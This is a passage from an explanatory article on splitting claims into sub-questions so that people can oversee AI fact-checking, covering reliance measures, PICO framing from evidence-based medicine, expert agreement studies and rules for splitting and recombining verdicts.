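# Breaking questions into parts to help people oversee AI fact-checking

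## What an overseer of AI fact-checking has to decide

AI fact-checking means using an AI system to find out whether a statement is true. The statement may come from a politician, a health website or another AI system. The checking system, now usually a large language model with access to a search engine, looks for sources, reasons from them and returns a judgement. A person, the overseer, then has to decide whether to accept the judgement, reject it or look further. Overseers may be editors, doctors, content moderators, or the paid raters whose assessments AI companies use to train and test their models. They may know a great deal about the subject or nothing.

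People who oversee AI fact-checking have to judge systems that are often better at the task than they are but still make mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a fact-checking system at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's family of models. The system rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Crowd workers who could use the web but not the system rated 75.1% of the same sentences correctly. An overseer who overrules such a system on a hunch will usually be wrong, while one who accepts all its ratings will accept a wrong one about one time in eight.

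An overseer should check a system's judgement when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the judgement is right, *L* is the time lost by accepting a wrong one, and *c* is the time needed for a check that would settle the matter. If *p* is 0.877 and a check takes three minutes, the overseer should check whenever a mistake would waste more than about 24 minutes. Real overseers rarely know *p* for the claim in front of them, and their checks don't always settle the matter. How well they can estimate *p* and whether a check settles the matter depend partly on what the system shows them.

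### One claim, shown two ways

At a minimum, a system can return an end-to-end verdict, which is a single judgement on the whole claim, such as true or false, without the steps that led to it. Alternatively, it can return a structured breakdown, in which it splits the claim into smaller statements, or sub-claims, judges each one separately and then combines the results. This general method is called decomposition.

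A claim about buffalo shows the difference. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, used it in a fact-checking experiment with 233 crowd workers. In paraphrase it runs: the wild water buffalo is an endangered species that will probably die out soon, with fewer than 1,000 animals left, most of them in India. The claim is false. Suppose that the system reaches the right verdict and traces the fault to the last part. The overseer could then see either of these:

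| Display | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| End-to-end verdict | False |
| Structured breakdown | 1. The species is endangered: true. 2. It will probably die out soon: true. 3. Fewer than 1,000 animals remain, most of them in India: false. Whole claim: false. |

An overseer who sees only the verdict "false" doesn't know where to start checking. With the breakdown, they can go straight to the population figures. But the last part joins a number to a place, so a verdict of "false" on it doesn't show which of the two is wrong. The other two parts overlap so much that checking both is almost checking the same thing twice.

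A breakdown can contain more than sub-answers. Jain and colleagues trained their system to split a sentence into its factual claims, search the web for evidence on each one, pick out quotations, reason from them, and rate each claim before rating the sentence. The designer of an overseer's screen can choose which of this material to show.

### Where the idea comes from

Medicine was already breaking questions into parts in the 1990s. *Evidence based medicine* (1995) described its subject as a process of turning clinical problems into questions and then systematically finding, appraising and using research to answer them. *The Well-built Clinical Question* (Richardson, Wilson and colleagues, 1995) explained how to build such a question from four parts: the patient or problem, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. It credited this "anatomy" to a 1993 article by Oxman, Sackett and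 Guyatt, and doctors now know it as PICO, with the P standing for population. In one of its cases, a student has a sinus infection, and the doctor has heard that three days of antibiotics might be enough instead of ten. The well-built question asks whether, in adults with acute maxillary sinusitis, a 3-day course of a named drug cures as many people as a 10-day course, with fewer adverse effects and lower costs. Evidence synthesis starts from a question of this kind and finds, appraises and combines all the relevant studies by a stated method, most often in a systematic review. Reviewers rate each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or conduct have distorted its result. Many of them use signalling questions, which are narrow questions about how the researchers ran the study, such as whether the staff who enrolled patients could foresee who would get which treatment.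 They then apply a rule to the answers to reach a rating.

The standard method for rating a whole body of evidence is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Its working group introduced it in *Grading quality of evidence and strength of recommendations* (2004), objecting that guideline organisations used incompatible codes, so the same evidence and advice could be rated "II-2, B" by one and "C+, 1" by another. GRADE rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Its users judge explicitly, in order, how good the evidence is on each outcome, which outcomes are critical to the decision, how good the evidence is across those outcomes, whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and how strongly to recommend the treatment. *Grading quality of evidence and strength of recommendations* argued that people who make such judgements implicitly are more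 prone to error and bias, and that guideline users should be able to assess the judgements behind a recommendation. An overseer of AI fact-checking is in much the same position as a guideline's reader. The method has changed since, but the current guidance, which opens with *Core GRADE 1* (2025), still begins by putting the question into PICO form.

Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) observed in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* that a machine's verdict of "half-true" is of little use by itself, since the reader can't tell which parts of the claim are true. To break claims into parts, they hired eight annotators to read the explanations that PolitiFact, an American political fact-checking site, publishes with its rulings, and to write the yes-no questions those explanations answered. The annotators wrote 6,555 questions on 1,200 claims. Some of the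 questions went beyond the wording of the claim. For example, a Facebook post alleged that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order for all federal vehicles to be electric. One annotator asked whether the purchases were improper insider trading, which the post only implied, and the answer was no.

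People do not all split a claim in the same way, so studies of decomposition have to report how far their raters agree. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters each call half of all claims true, they will agree on half of them by luck, so if they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5. In Chen and colleagues' study, three authors compared different annotators' questions on the same claims to see which had no counterpart. Their kappa was 0.52.

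The most ambitious version of the idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In spring 2018 Andreas Stuhlmüller of the research organisation Ought gave a series of talks on "factored cognition", which Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent tasks. It is central to Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training powerful AI safely. In that proposal, a person answers hard questions by delegating sub-questions to copies of a model, and the next model learns to imitate the person and the copies working together. The hope for oversight is that someone who could not judge the final answer could still judge each small step towards it. Ought contrasts systems whose reasoning steps people supervise directly with systems whose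 developers supervise only the final results.

Checking the parts of an argument separately depends a good deal on the parts being "mostly independent". In January 2020 Ought published a test in which each participant saw one step of an argument about a movie review, but not the review or the other steps. The method exposed some of the invalid arguments, because they contained steps that looked implausible on their own. It cannot expose an argument whose steps are each sound but don't fit together. In an example from Chen and colleagues, PolitiFact rated a comparison by Biden half-true because its statistics, though each correct, came from different periods. An overseer would catch this only if someone had included a question about whether the figures were comparable.

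### Measuring reliance

An overseer can err by accepting AI advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition from earlier work, in which *appropriate* reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Reliance is separate from trust, and people sometimes follow advisers they don't trust. Trust is an attitude that researchers ask about in questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour they can observe.

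The obvious way to measure reliance is to count how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, objected that this count mixes two kinds of case. Someone who already had the right answer and then sees the AI confirm it has not shown any skill at judging advice. So they have each participant answer first, then show the AI's advice, then ask for a final answer. They leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the start, and compute two ratios from the rest:

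- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong.

A low RAIR means under-reliance, and a low RSR means over-reliance.

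Take ten true-or-false claims. The AI is right on seven of them, and the overseer, working alone, is right on five:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer right at first | 3 | 2 |
| Overseer wrong at first | 4 | 1 |

Only the four claims in the bottom left and the two in the top right count towards the measures. Suppose the overseer switches to the AI's answer on three of the four, and holds firm on one of the two. RAIR is then 3/4, or 75%, and RSR is 1/2, or 50%. Here is that overseer beside some more extreme ones, on the assumption that nobody changes an answer the AI has confirmed:

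| Overseer | RAIR | RSR | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches on 3 of 4, holds firm on 1 of 2 | 75% | 50% | 7 of 10 |
| Accepts all advice | 100% | 0% | 7 of 10 |
| Ignores all advice | 0% | 100% | 5 of 10 |
| Always tells good advice from bad | 100% | 100% | 9 of 10 |

The overseer who thinks about each case and the one who accepts everything both get the same score as the AI without an overseer, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for results that beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Only the overseer in the last row meets that standard, and even that overseer misses one claim because the AI confirmed a mistake.

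Real people are some way from the last row. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI designed to be right on exactly half of the 16 reviews. When the AI gave only its advice, participants' RAIR was 29.6% and their RSR 71.9%, so their main failing was under-reliance. Nobody had told them how accurate the AI was, though, and caution is reasonable when an adviser is right half the time. When the system also highlighted the words that had influenced its prediction, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR fell to 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that people had not simply accepted more advice regardless of whether it was right. That conclusion is a little too strong. The nine-point rise in RAIR only just reached statistical significance, so the study could not rule out a real fall of two or three points in RSR.

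These ratios often rest on very few cases. In the study by He and colleagues, each participant saw ten claims, three of them with wrong advice, so one person's RSR rests on three cases at most, and on fewer if the person started out wrong. Both ratios also leave out an overseer's third option, which is to look further. Guo and colleagues (2024) object that the usual definition is all-or-nothing, and that it doesn't separate people who misjudge how likely the AI is to be right from people who judge that correctly but weigh the consequences differently from the researcher. An overseer who accepts a doubtful answer because a mistake wouldn't matter has not misjudged how likely the AI is to be right, and may not have made an error at all.

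### How sure the system is, and how good the evidence is

An overseer may also see statements of confidence, which come in two easily confused kinds. Model confidence is an AI system's estimate of the chance that its own answer is correct. Jain and colleagues compute it by running their model 50 times on the same sentence, discarding runs with wrongly formatted output, and taking the most common rating as the answer. The confidence is the share of the remaining runs that gave this rating. If 40 runs remain and 38 of them agree, the confidence is 95%.

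Certainty of evidence describes the studies rather than the AI system. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) define it as confidence that the true effect of a treatment lies on one side of a threshold, such as the smallest difference patients would care about, or within a particular range. It depends on how many studies there are, how well they were run and whether their results agree. Reviewers express it as one of GRADE's four levels, not as a percentage.

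Suppose someone asks whether a herbal remedy shortens colds, and the only research is two small, badly run trials. The right answer is that the evidence is of very low certainty. A good system will give that answer nearly every time, so its model confidence might well be 95%. That figure is confidence in its assessment of the evidence, but an overseer who sees "95%" next to the remedy's name may easily read it as a 95% chance that the remedy works.

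The two quantities also call for different responses. When the system is confident that the evidence is poor, only better trials can show whether the remedy works, so rechecking the system's work won't settle the question. If the evidence is solid but the system's runs disagree, perhaps because each search found different pages, the overseer may be able to settle the question in minutes by reading the sources.

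Model confidence also has a limitation, because it measures agreement between runs, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will have a confidence of 100%. Confidence is meaningful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. Jain and colleagues found their scores fairly well calibrated. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the system was right 60.5% of the time, far below its overall 87.7%.

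### What a breakdown might gain and lose

Breaking a claim into parts makes it easier to check. An overseer can look up whether an animal's population is below 1,000 more easily than whether a sentence of four assertions is true. A breakdown also shows where an error is, so the overseer can reject one part and keep the rest. Chen and colleagues add that explicit sub-answers make inconsistencies easier to spot. If every part comes out true but the verdict is "false", the overseer can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing anything about the animal. Research on human-AI teams in general also offers some support. These teams often do worse than the better of their two members working alone, but Jain and colleagues cite a review that found better prospects when the AI completes parts of a task instead of the whole.

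But checking a claim in parts takes more effort. In the step-by-step version of the experiment by He and colleagues, participants judged three sub-claims for every claim, with three documents for each. The comparison group had the same nine documents on a single page, so the step-by-step version added thirty judgements over ten claims but no extra documents to read. People tend to skimp on that sort of work, and a breakdown that an overseer only skims may be no more useful than a verdict. Jain and colleagues note that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between the effort of thinking and its benefit.

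It may even be worse, because a wrong answer in neat steps can look careful. Schemmer and colleagues say that people sometimes take an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) surveys experiments and reports that explanations have often failed to help people rely on AI appropriately, and in many studies have made their reliance less appropriate. It is uncertain how far this applies to breakdowns, because all five of the earlier experiments that Schemmer and colleagues tabulate tested "feature importance", which marks the inputs that most influenced the AI's prediction but doesn't give people steps to check.

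*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) comes closer. It compared a single fused piece of AI advice with advice split by modality, the kind of data behind it. Participants overrode wrong advice less often when it was split. Written explanations did no comparable harm. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without them and 37.7% with them, a gap well within chance. Because the advice was split by kind of data rather than by sub-claim, the result is only a warning for fact-checking.

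How much the parts help an overseer probably depends a good deal on the evidence shown with each one. An overseer who sees only "true, true, false" has to take three assertions on trust instead of one. If the "false" comes with a census figure and a link to the survey behind it, the overseer can check it in a minute or two and find out whether the system was wrong.

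## Turning a claim into a question that evidence can answer

Before an AI system can look for evidence on a claim, it has to settle what the claim means. "Vitamin C prevents colds" doesn't specify who takes the vitamin, how much they take, when they start, or whether a shorter cold counts. A system that fills these gaps without showing its choices can do every later step well and still answer the wrong question. PICO, the four-part template from medicine, lets an overseer see these choices.

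### Vitamin C, one part at a time

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, wants its reviewers to state their main objective in a single sentence. Thomas, Kneale and colleagues (2024), in *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address*, recommend a sentence that names the intervention, the health problem and the kind of people. Getting from the vitamin C claim to such a sentence takes about five steps:

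1. Choose the population. The claim seems to be about everyone, but someone training for a marathon may differ from an office worker.
2. Pin down the intervention. People can take vitamin C every day all winter, or only once their nose starts to run. The dose matters too. Cochrane's *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold*, a review from 2013, counted only trials of at least 0.2 grams a day.
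3. Name the comparison. The review accepted only trials with a placebo group. Colds end by themselves, and people who expect a pill to work may report milder ones.
4. Define the outcome. "Preventing colds" most naturally means that fewer people catch one. The review measured this as the share of participants who had at least one cold during the trial. It measured the length of each cold separately.
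5. Put the parts back into a sentence, and ask whether any study could answer it.

The parts don't all need the same precision. Thomas and colleagues mention reviews that define the stage of a breast cancer very exactly, and others that take one drug and accept any stage. But a part needs to be precise if changing it would change the answer, and for vitamin C several parts do. The claim turns into at least four questions, all with a placebo as the comparison:

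| Who | What they take | Outcome | What the trials found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in general | Vitamin C every day | Catching a cold | Hardly any difference |
| People under short spells of extreme physical stress | Vitamin C every day | Catching a cold | Far fewer colds |
| Adults and children | Vitamin C every day | How long a cold lasts | Slightly shorter colds |
| People who already have a cold | Vitamin C from the first symptoms | How long the cold lasts | No consistent effect |

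No single verdict fits all four rows. "False" is about right for the office worker but wrong for the marathon runner. "Partly true" is defensible, but both of them would probably take it as a reason to buy tablets. The last two rows are especially easy to confuse because they differ mainly in when people start. Someone might read that vitamin C shortens colds and buy some on the first day of a cold, though that result applies to people who were already taking it before they got sick.

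Even the second row covers a narrower group than it seems to. According to *Vitamin C and Infections*, three of the row's five trials studied marathon runners in South Africa, and the other two studied Canadian soldiers on a winter exercise and schoolchildren at a skiing camp in the Swiss Alps. We can't infer much from these trials about someone who jogs twice a week, and *The Long History of Vitamin C* describes a later trial in Korean soldiers that found a smaller benefit. *Vitamin C and Infections* also reports fewer colds among British men who took the vitamin in trials from the 1970s or earlier, when British diets contained little of it, so people with poor diets may need a separate row.

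Splitting can make a question too narrow. Thomas and colleagues warn that a narrow question may leave very little evidence, and that reviewers can choose a scope that produces the result they want. A seller of vitamin tablets who asks only about marathon runners will get a favourable answer without misreporting any trial. Cochrane therefore requires reviewers to fix the PICO in advance. Thomas and colleagues also distinguish the PICO that reviewers plan from the PICO of the studies they find. An AI system can substitute the second for the first, for example by answering a question about joggers with trials of marathon runners. An overseer who sees both PICOs side by side can catch this.

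### Five clinicians and ten abstracts

Dozens of trials have tested vitamin C against colds, but most health claims that people make online have far less evidence behind them. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how well a fact-checking system could possibly do on such claims, so they had five clinical experts check claims from Reddit forums where patients trade advice on conditions such as epilepsy and cystic fibrosis.

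For each claim, a program searched a database of roughly 800,000 abstracts of randomised trials and returned ten. The expert rated how relevant each abstract was to the claim's population, intervention and outcome, and then rated its overall relevance. If the abstract was relevant, the expert marked whether it supported or refuted the claim. After sorting the abstracts into tiers, the expert gave the claim one of six labels, ranging from "Refutes" to "Supports" and including "Inconclusive" and "No Relevant Abstracts". The expert could add a second label based on their own clinical knowledge, and wrote a short explanation in plain language.

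All five experts checked the same 20 claims, in rounds of ten, five and five. They spent four hours in meetings with the researchers to talk through their disagreements. Agreement was still low after the second round, so Joseph and colleagues changed the set-up. They had a language model write out the population, intervention and outcome of each claim, screened out claims that a trial could not test, improved the search and clarified the instructions. These are the kappas from the last round:

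| What the experts judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Relevance of an abstract's intervention | 0.714 |
| Relevance of its population | 0.416 |
| Relevance of its outcome | 0.200 |
| Relevance of the abstract overall | 0.155 |
| Whether the abstract supports the claim | 0.170 |
| Whether all the evidence supports the claim | 0.124 |
| Whether the claim is right, in the expert's own opinion | −0.184 |

Joseph and colleagues had hoped for about 0.5, and only the intervention reached that. The order of the first three is unsurprising, because anyone who can read an abstract can see whether the trial tested pineapple juice. It takes more judgement to decide whether its patients were similar enough to the person who posted, and still more to decide whether a laboratory measure of inflammation is relevant to blocked sinuses.

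The experts agreed less on overall relevance than on any of the three parts. This is some support for showing an overseer the parts, because a single rating of relevance would have hidden that the experts mostly agreed on whether a trial had tested the right treatment.

The final labels were less encouraging. In the last round, five experts each judged five claims, and 20 of the 25 judgements were "No Relevant Abstracts". All five experts chose that label for three of the claims. Each check took an expert about 20 minutes. If a system is right 87.7% of the time, the rule in the previous section implies that a 20-minute check is worth making only if a mistake would waste nearly three hours. That calculation assumes the check settles whether the claim is true, and most of these checks didn't.

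### Why the claims resisted checking

Joseph and colleagues give four reasons why some of the claims were untestable. Some claims contain no intervention. Others involve one that researchers could not ethically assign, such as smoking. Others involve a combination that is impractical to test in a trial. For example, one person with epilepsy asked whether grapefruit interferes with two particular seizure drugs, which no trial has examined. Finally, some claims could be tested in a trial, but researchers have no reason to run one because the result would be of no use to medicine.

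Vague wording also caused trouble. One poster had read that pineapple juice is good for sinus issues but didn't say how soon it should work. Another mentioned herbs "proven" to help with "regulating the cycle", which some experts took to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others skipping periods.

The experts thought that the post about herbs also rested on a false premise, that the menstrual cycle affects methylphenidate, a stimulant. The poster took the drug and felt that it more or less stopped working in the last ten days of each cycle. A doctor had suggested contraceptive pills, and the poster wondered about herbs instead. The experts disagreed about whether a false premise should count against the claim about herbs. One expert objected that ADHD doesn't affect the menstrual cycle, but the poster had suggested that the cycle affects the medication. The frame may have encouraged this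 mistake by leaving out the medication, which was what the poster was worried about. It gave the population as people with ADHD, the intervention as herbs and the outcome as regulating the menstrual cycle.

Experts who read a claim the same way can still disagree about how serious an inaccuracy is. Suppose pineapple juice does help the sinuses a little, but not within days. One expert might call the claim slightly off, while another might call it a harmful falsehood because it could lead a patient with cystic fibrosis to put off proper treatment. Joseph and colleagues found that experts who chose different labels often gave similar explanations, and accepted each other's as valid. Judges can also choose the same label for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared clinicians with AI judges on whether a chatbot's medical answers were complete. When both called an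 answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases.

Another likely cause, which Joseph and colleagues don't discuss, is that they left the comparison (the C) out of PICO because people on Reddit rarely mention one. Hughes and Song (2024) had also dropped it in *Identifying and Aligning Medical Claims Made on Social Media with Medical Evidence*, reasoning that a comparator is always an intervention itself. But the choice of comparator can determine the answer. In Hughes and Song's example of a PICO question, ibuprofen is compared with a placebo for reducing the pain of a broken bone. The answer could well be different if ibuprofen were compared with morphine.

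One claim in the second round, for example, came from a patient with lupus who had written that their doctor wanted them back on prednisone, a steroid, to reduce inflammation in the kidneys. The experts read the same ten abstracts. One concluded that they supported the claim, others that they partially supported it, and another that they partially refuted it. Yet another found none of them relevant, because every group in every trial had received prednisone, so the trials could only show what a second drug added. If the last expert read the abstracts correctly, the others were drawing conclusions about prednisone from trials that hadn't tested it. Asking "compared with what?" at the start would have brought this up.

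### How much weight the numbers can bear

Joseph and colleagues warn against generalising from the kappas, which come from only five claims. The kappa for overall support is also low partly because of how kappa is calculated. When one label makes up 80% of the judgements, raters will often agree by chance, so even frequent agreement raises kappa little. Joseph and colleagues don't report the raw agreement, but if they used the standard formula for more than two raters, their counts imply that pairs of experts agreed 70% of the time, compared with 65.8% expected by chance. Kappa is then (0.700 − 0.658) / (1 − 0.658), or 0.12. So the five experts could have agreed completely on three of the five claims and still produced a kappa that looks like near-total disagreement.

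The same thing happens in larger samples. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had pairs of medical experts judge 114 passages from chatbot answers. A person or an AI judge had already suspected nearly all of these passages of containing an error. The two experts agreed on 81% of the passages, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.05 because when they agreed, the label was almost always "error".

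The negative kappa for expert opinion is harder to dismiss. With five raters the lowest possible value is −0.25, so −0.184 means that the experts gave nearly the same mix of labels to every claim. Part of the reason may be that experts who felt they didn't know the field could choose the label "No Expert Opinion", so some of the disagreement may have been about who felt qualified to answer. With only five claims, the result may also be due to chance.

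The evidence given to the experts was another problem. Three of the five final claims were about possible side effects: bloating from stimulants, and dandruff and severe premenstrual symptoms from Trikafta, a cystic fibrosis drug. Thomas and colleagues note that the best data on adverse effects sometimes come from studies that aren't randomised, but the experts saw only abstracts of randomised trials. The search for abstracts was also weak. Joseph and colleagues tried eight ways of matching claims to abstracts on a small test set, and none averaged above 1.7 for overall relevance, where 1 is irrelevant and 2 is somewhat relevant. The experts could not run their own searches, so "No Relevant Abstracts" may sometimes mean only that the program missed the right ones.

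The study also can't show whether writing out the population, intervention and outcome helped, because the researchers changed the search, the instructions and the choice of claims at the same time. It does show that writing these out wasn't enough to make experts agree. The individual cases are better evidence than the kappas. It seems unlikely that a better search engine would have produced one correct label for each of the posts about herbs and prednisone.

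### Checking as a conversation

Joseph and colleagues conclude that medical fact-checking should be a dialogue, like one between a doctor and a patient, rather than a one-step verdict on a claim. Their proposed system would ask the person what they meant and gently point out any mistaken assumption. If it found no relevant evidence, it would say so and guide the person towards a related question that studies can answer, or abstain if there was none. Where experts differ, it would explain their views instead of reducing them to one label. It would use evidence weaker than trials only when nothing better was available, and would make that clear. When it couldn't reach the person, it could answer each plausible reading of the claim separately.

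They did not build this system, and they expect it to be slow and hard to scale. Other work supports parts of the idea. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) observes that patients generally leave out necessary details in their first message, often because they don't know which ones matter. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots, one of which asked clarifying questions. On average, participants preferred the one that asked questions for its helpfulness, relevance and how well it understood their goals. But they had no clear preference about which to use in future, and the two chatbots also had different screen layouts. The study measured what people thought of the answers, not whether the answers were right.

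Questions also have to be easy to notice. In an earlier study by Sayres and colleagues, a chatbot scattered its questions through long answers. Only one in ten participants answered any of the questions directly, and one participant thought they were rhetorical.

Asking more questions can improve an answer, but it also tries the person's patience. Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, trained models to ask another question only if the expected improvement in the final answer exceeded *c* × *n*, where *c* is the penalty for a question and *n* is the number asked so far. With one model, answer quality on one dataset rose from 0.57 without questions to 0.72 with them, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers set the penalty to zero, the model kept asking and quality fell to 0.51. But another language model simulated the users, and "quality" meant how well an answer suited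 the user. Factual errors became rarer with one model and more common with another. Dialogue seems to be a good way to find out what somebody is asking, but nobody in these studies tested whether it helps an overseer spot a wrong answer.

### What an overseer can check in the frame

An overseer without medical training can still check much of a frame. The easiest part is the intervention, where even the experts largely agreed. The overseer checks whether the treatment is the same, at a similar dose and started at a similar time. The comparison is often nearly as easy. If everyone in a trial took the treatment, the trial can't show whether it works. For the population, a non-expert can see that a trial studied marathon runners and the claim is about office workers, but can't always tell whether the difference matters. For the outcome, an expert needs to judge whether a blood test is a fair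 stand-in for feeling better, but the person who made the claim is usually the best judge of whether the frame includes the outcome they care about. These are inferences from how clinicians did, since Joseph and colleagues didn't test anyone else.

A system should return "not answerable as stated" when two reasonable readings of a claim lead to different answers and it can't find out which one the person meant. "Vitamin C prevents colds" is such a claim if the system knows nothing about who is asking. The reply should list the readings with their answers, as in the table above. If all reasonable readings lead to the same answer, the system should give it, even if the wording is vague.

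A fact-checking system should distinguish "no study could test this" from "the search found nothing", because an overseer would respond to them differently. If no study could test the claim, the overseer can stop looking for trials and ask whether some other kind of evidence would do. If the search found nothing, they might try another search. Neither reply means that the claim is false, and an overseer should be suspicious of any system that labels a claim "false" because evidence is missing.

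A wrongly framed question usually shows signs that an overseer can learn to notice. The simplest test is to compare the framed question with the original claim and see what is missing, as the medication was in the post about herbs. Another sign is that all the sources have the same gap, such as ten trials of the right drug, none of which measured the right outcome. The search may be at fault, but the question may also be about something nobody studies. When two careful checkers give opposite labels but accept each other's explanations, they have probably answered different questions or set different standards for what counts as true. More evidence won't resolve the disagreement until someone rewrites the question.

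## Splitting the question and recombining the answers

Once a system has settled what a claim means, it needs a way to split the claim into parts and a rule for combining the answers. It can judge every part correctly and still get the whole claim wrong if the parts leave something out or the combining rule is bad.

### Three ways to split a claim

The most common method is to split a sentence into atomic sub-claims, each of which states a single fact. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, give the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921. A careless split may produce the sub-claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which someone who sees only that sub-claim can't check. Their system therefore replaces "He" with Einstein's name.

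Chen and colleagues split political claims into yes-no questions. Literal questions follow from the claim's wording, while implied ones take outside knowledge to think of. For the claim that no other country has as many gun deaths as the United States, a literal question is whether the United States has the most gun deaths. An implied question is whether it has the highest rate, because a large country can have the most deaths without being the most dangerous. Implied questions can decide the verdict, but they are hard for a machine to write. Given only the claim, their best model recovered 74% of the annotators' literal questions and 18% of the implied ones. When it could also read the fact-checkers' explanation, it recovered 95% and 50%. Models have improved a lot since 2022, but some questions will still occur only to someone who has read the evidence, so a system should be able to add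 questions after it has searched for evidence.

A question can also contain an unstated assumption. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, give the example "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". The obvious question, "Which Bollywood movie won?", presupposes that one did and that there were Oscars that year, but the first ceremony was in 1929. Their method rewrites the question as a chain: was there an Oscar in 1928, if so did a Bollywood film win it, and if so which one? A "no" to the first question ends the chain and shows the overseer where the claim fails.

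### What makes a good split

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five tests of a good split. Both Chen and colleagues and Tran and colleagues give similar lists, and the three lists can be combined into roughly four tests. In the table below, the examples about the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, come from *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024), and the last example comes from Tran and colleagues.

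| Test | What it requires | A split that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The parts cover everything that affects whether the claim is true | A passage ends with what the Su-57's success will depend on, and the splitter leaves that out |
| Non-repeating | No two parts ask the same thing | "The buffalo is endangered" and "The buffalo will probably die out soon" |
| Checkable | Someone could look up each part without seeing the others | "One factor is its performance in combat situations", with no word on what it is a factor in |
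| Faithful | The parts add nothing and change nothing | A report of what people said they thought becomes a plain statement of what they believe |

Doing better on one of these tests can mean doing worse on another. The two bad splits of the Su-57 passage came from popular methods, FactScore and VeriScore. FactScore aims for the smallest possible facts and tends to produce fragments and repeats. VeriScore keeps only what someone could verify and tends to drop context.

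Claims about causes are especially easy to split badly. Tran and colleagues instruct the model to split "A because B" into A and B. One of their examples is a website that went offline because its database crashed. Both parts could be true even if the site went down for some other reason, and an overseer who saw both marked true would then accept a false explanation. The split needs a third part on whether the crash took the website offline.

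Bad splits may be fairly rare in practice. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 randomly chosen splits. Eleven had problems, most of them minor. Five of the eleven changed the meaning slightly, and no split left anything out.

### Rules for recombining the answers

The strictest rule is that a claim is true only if all its parts are. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule, as do Magomere and colleagues for single sentences. A majority rule accepts a claim if more than half of its parts are judged true. A third rule gives the whole claim the lowest grade that any part got. If the only grades are true and false, this is the same as requiring all parts to be true. But if a part can also be "unverified", then four true parts and one unverified part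 make the whole claim unverified, not false. Reviewers of clinical trials use a similar rule.

Majority voting works well when several judges answer the same question, because their errors tend to cancel out. It makes little sense for combining answers about different parts of one claim, because one part can be false even if all the others are true. Tran and colleagues describe their rule inconsistently, in one place as a majority vote and in another as a rule that rejects the claim if any part is refuted. Their main example, a claim about a gene variant, has two supported parts and one refuted part, so a majority vote would accept it and the other rule would reject it.

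Some systems give each part a score from 0 to 1 instead of a label. Taking the lowest score would let a single misjudged part decide the verdict, so Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean and accept a claim if that mean exceeds 0.5. Suppose four parts score 0.95. If the fifth scores 0.10, the harmonic mean is 5 / (4/0.95 + 1/0.10), or 0.35, and the system rejects the claim, whereas an ordinary average of 0.78 would pass it. If the fifth scores 0.30, the harmonic mean is 0.66 and the claim passes, although the system rated one part as probably false.

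Chen and colleagues combined the answers by taking the share that were "yes" and mapping it onto PolitiFact's six ratings. On 50 claims, the result was about one rating off on average. One reason was that some questions mattered more than others. For a claim about how the stock market reacted to three presidents' elections, two answers were "yes" and two were "no", which gives "half-true", but PolitiFact had rated the claim "barely true". Some questions were also irrelevant, and for a few, a "yes" counted against the claim. When one of the researchers removed the irrelevant questions, the average error fell from 1.05 ratings to 0.73. An overseer who sees the questions could also remove the irrelevant ones.

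### How errors add up

Suppose that a claim has five parts, that the system judges each one correctly 90% of the time, and that its errors are independent. Under the rule that all parts must hold:

- The system accepts a true claim only if it judges all five parts correctly. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%.
- It accepts a claim with one false part only if it misses that part and gets the other four right. The chance is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 7%, so it rejects such a claim 93% of the time.
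- It flags the false part and nothing else in 0.9 × 0.9⁴, or 59%, of cases. In another 31% it flags the false part along with at least one true part, and in 3% it flags only true parts.

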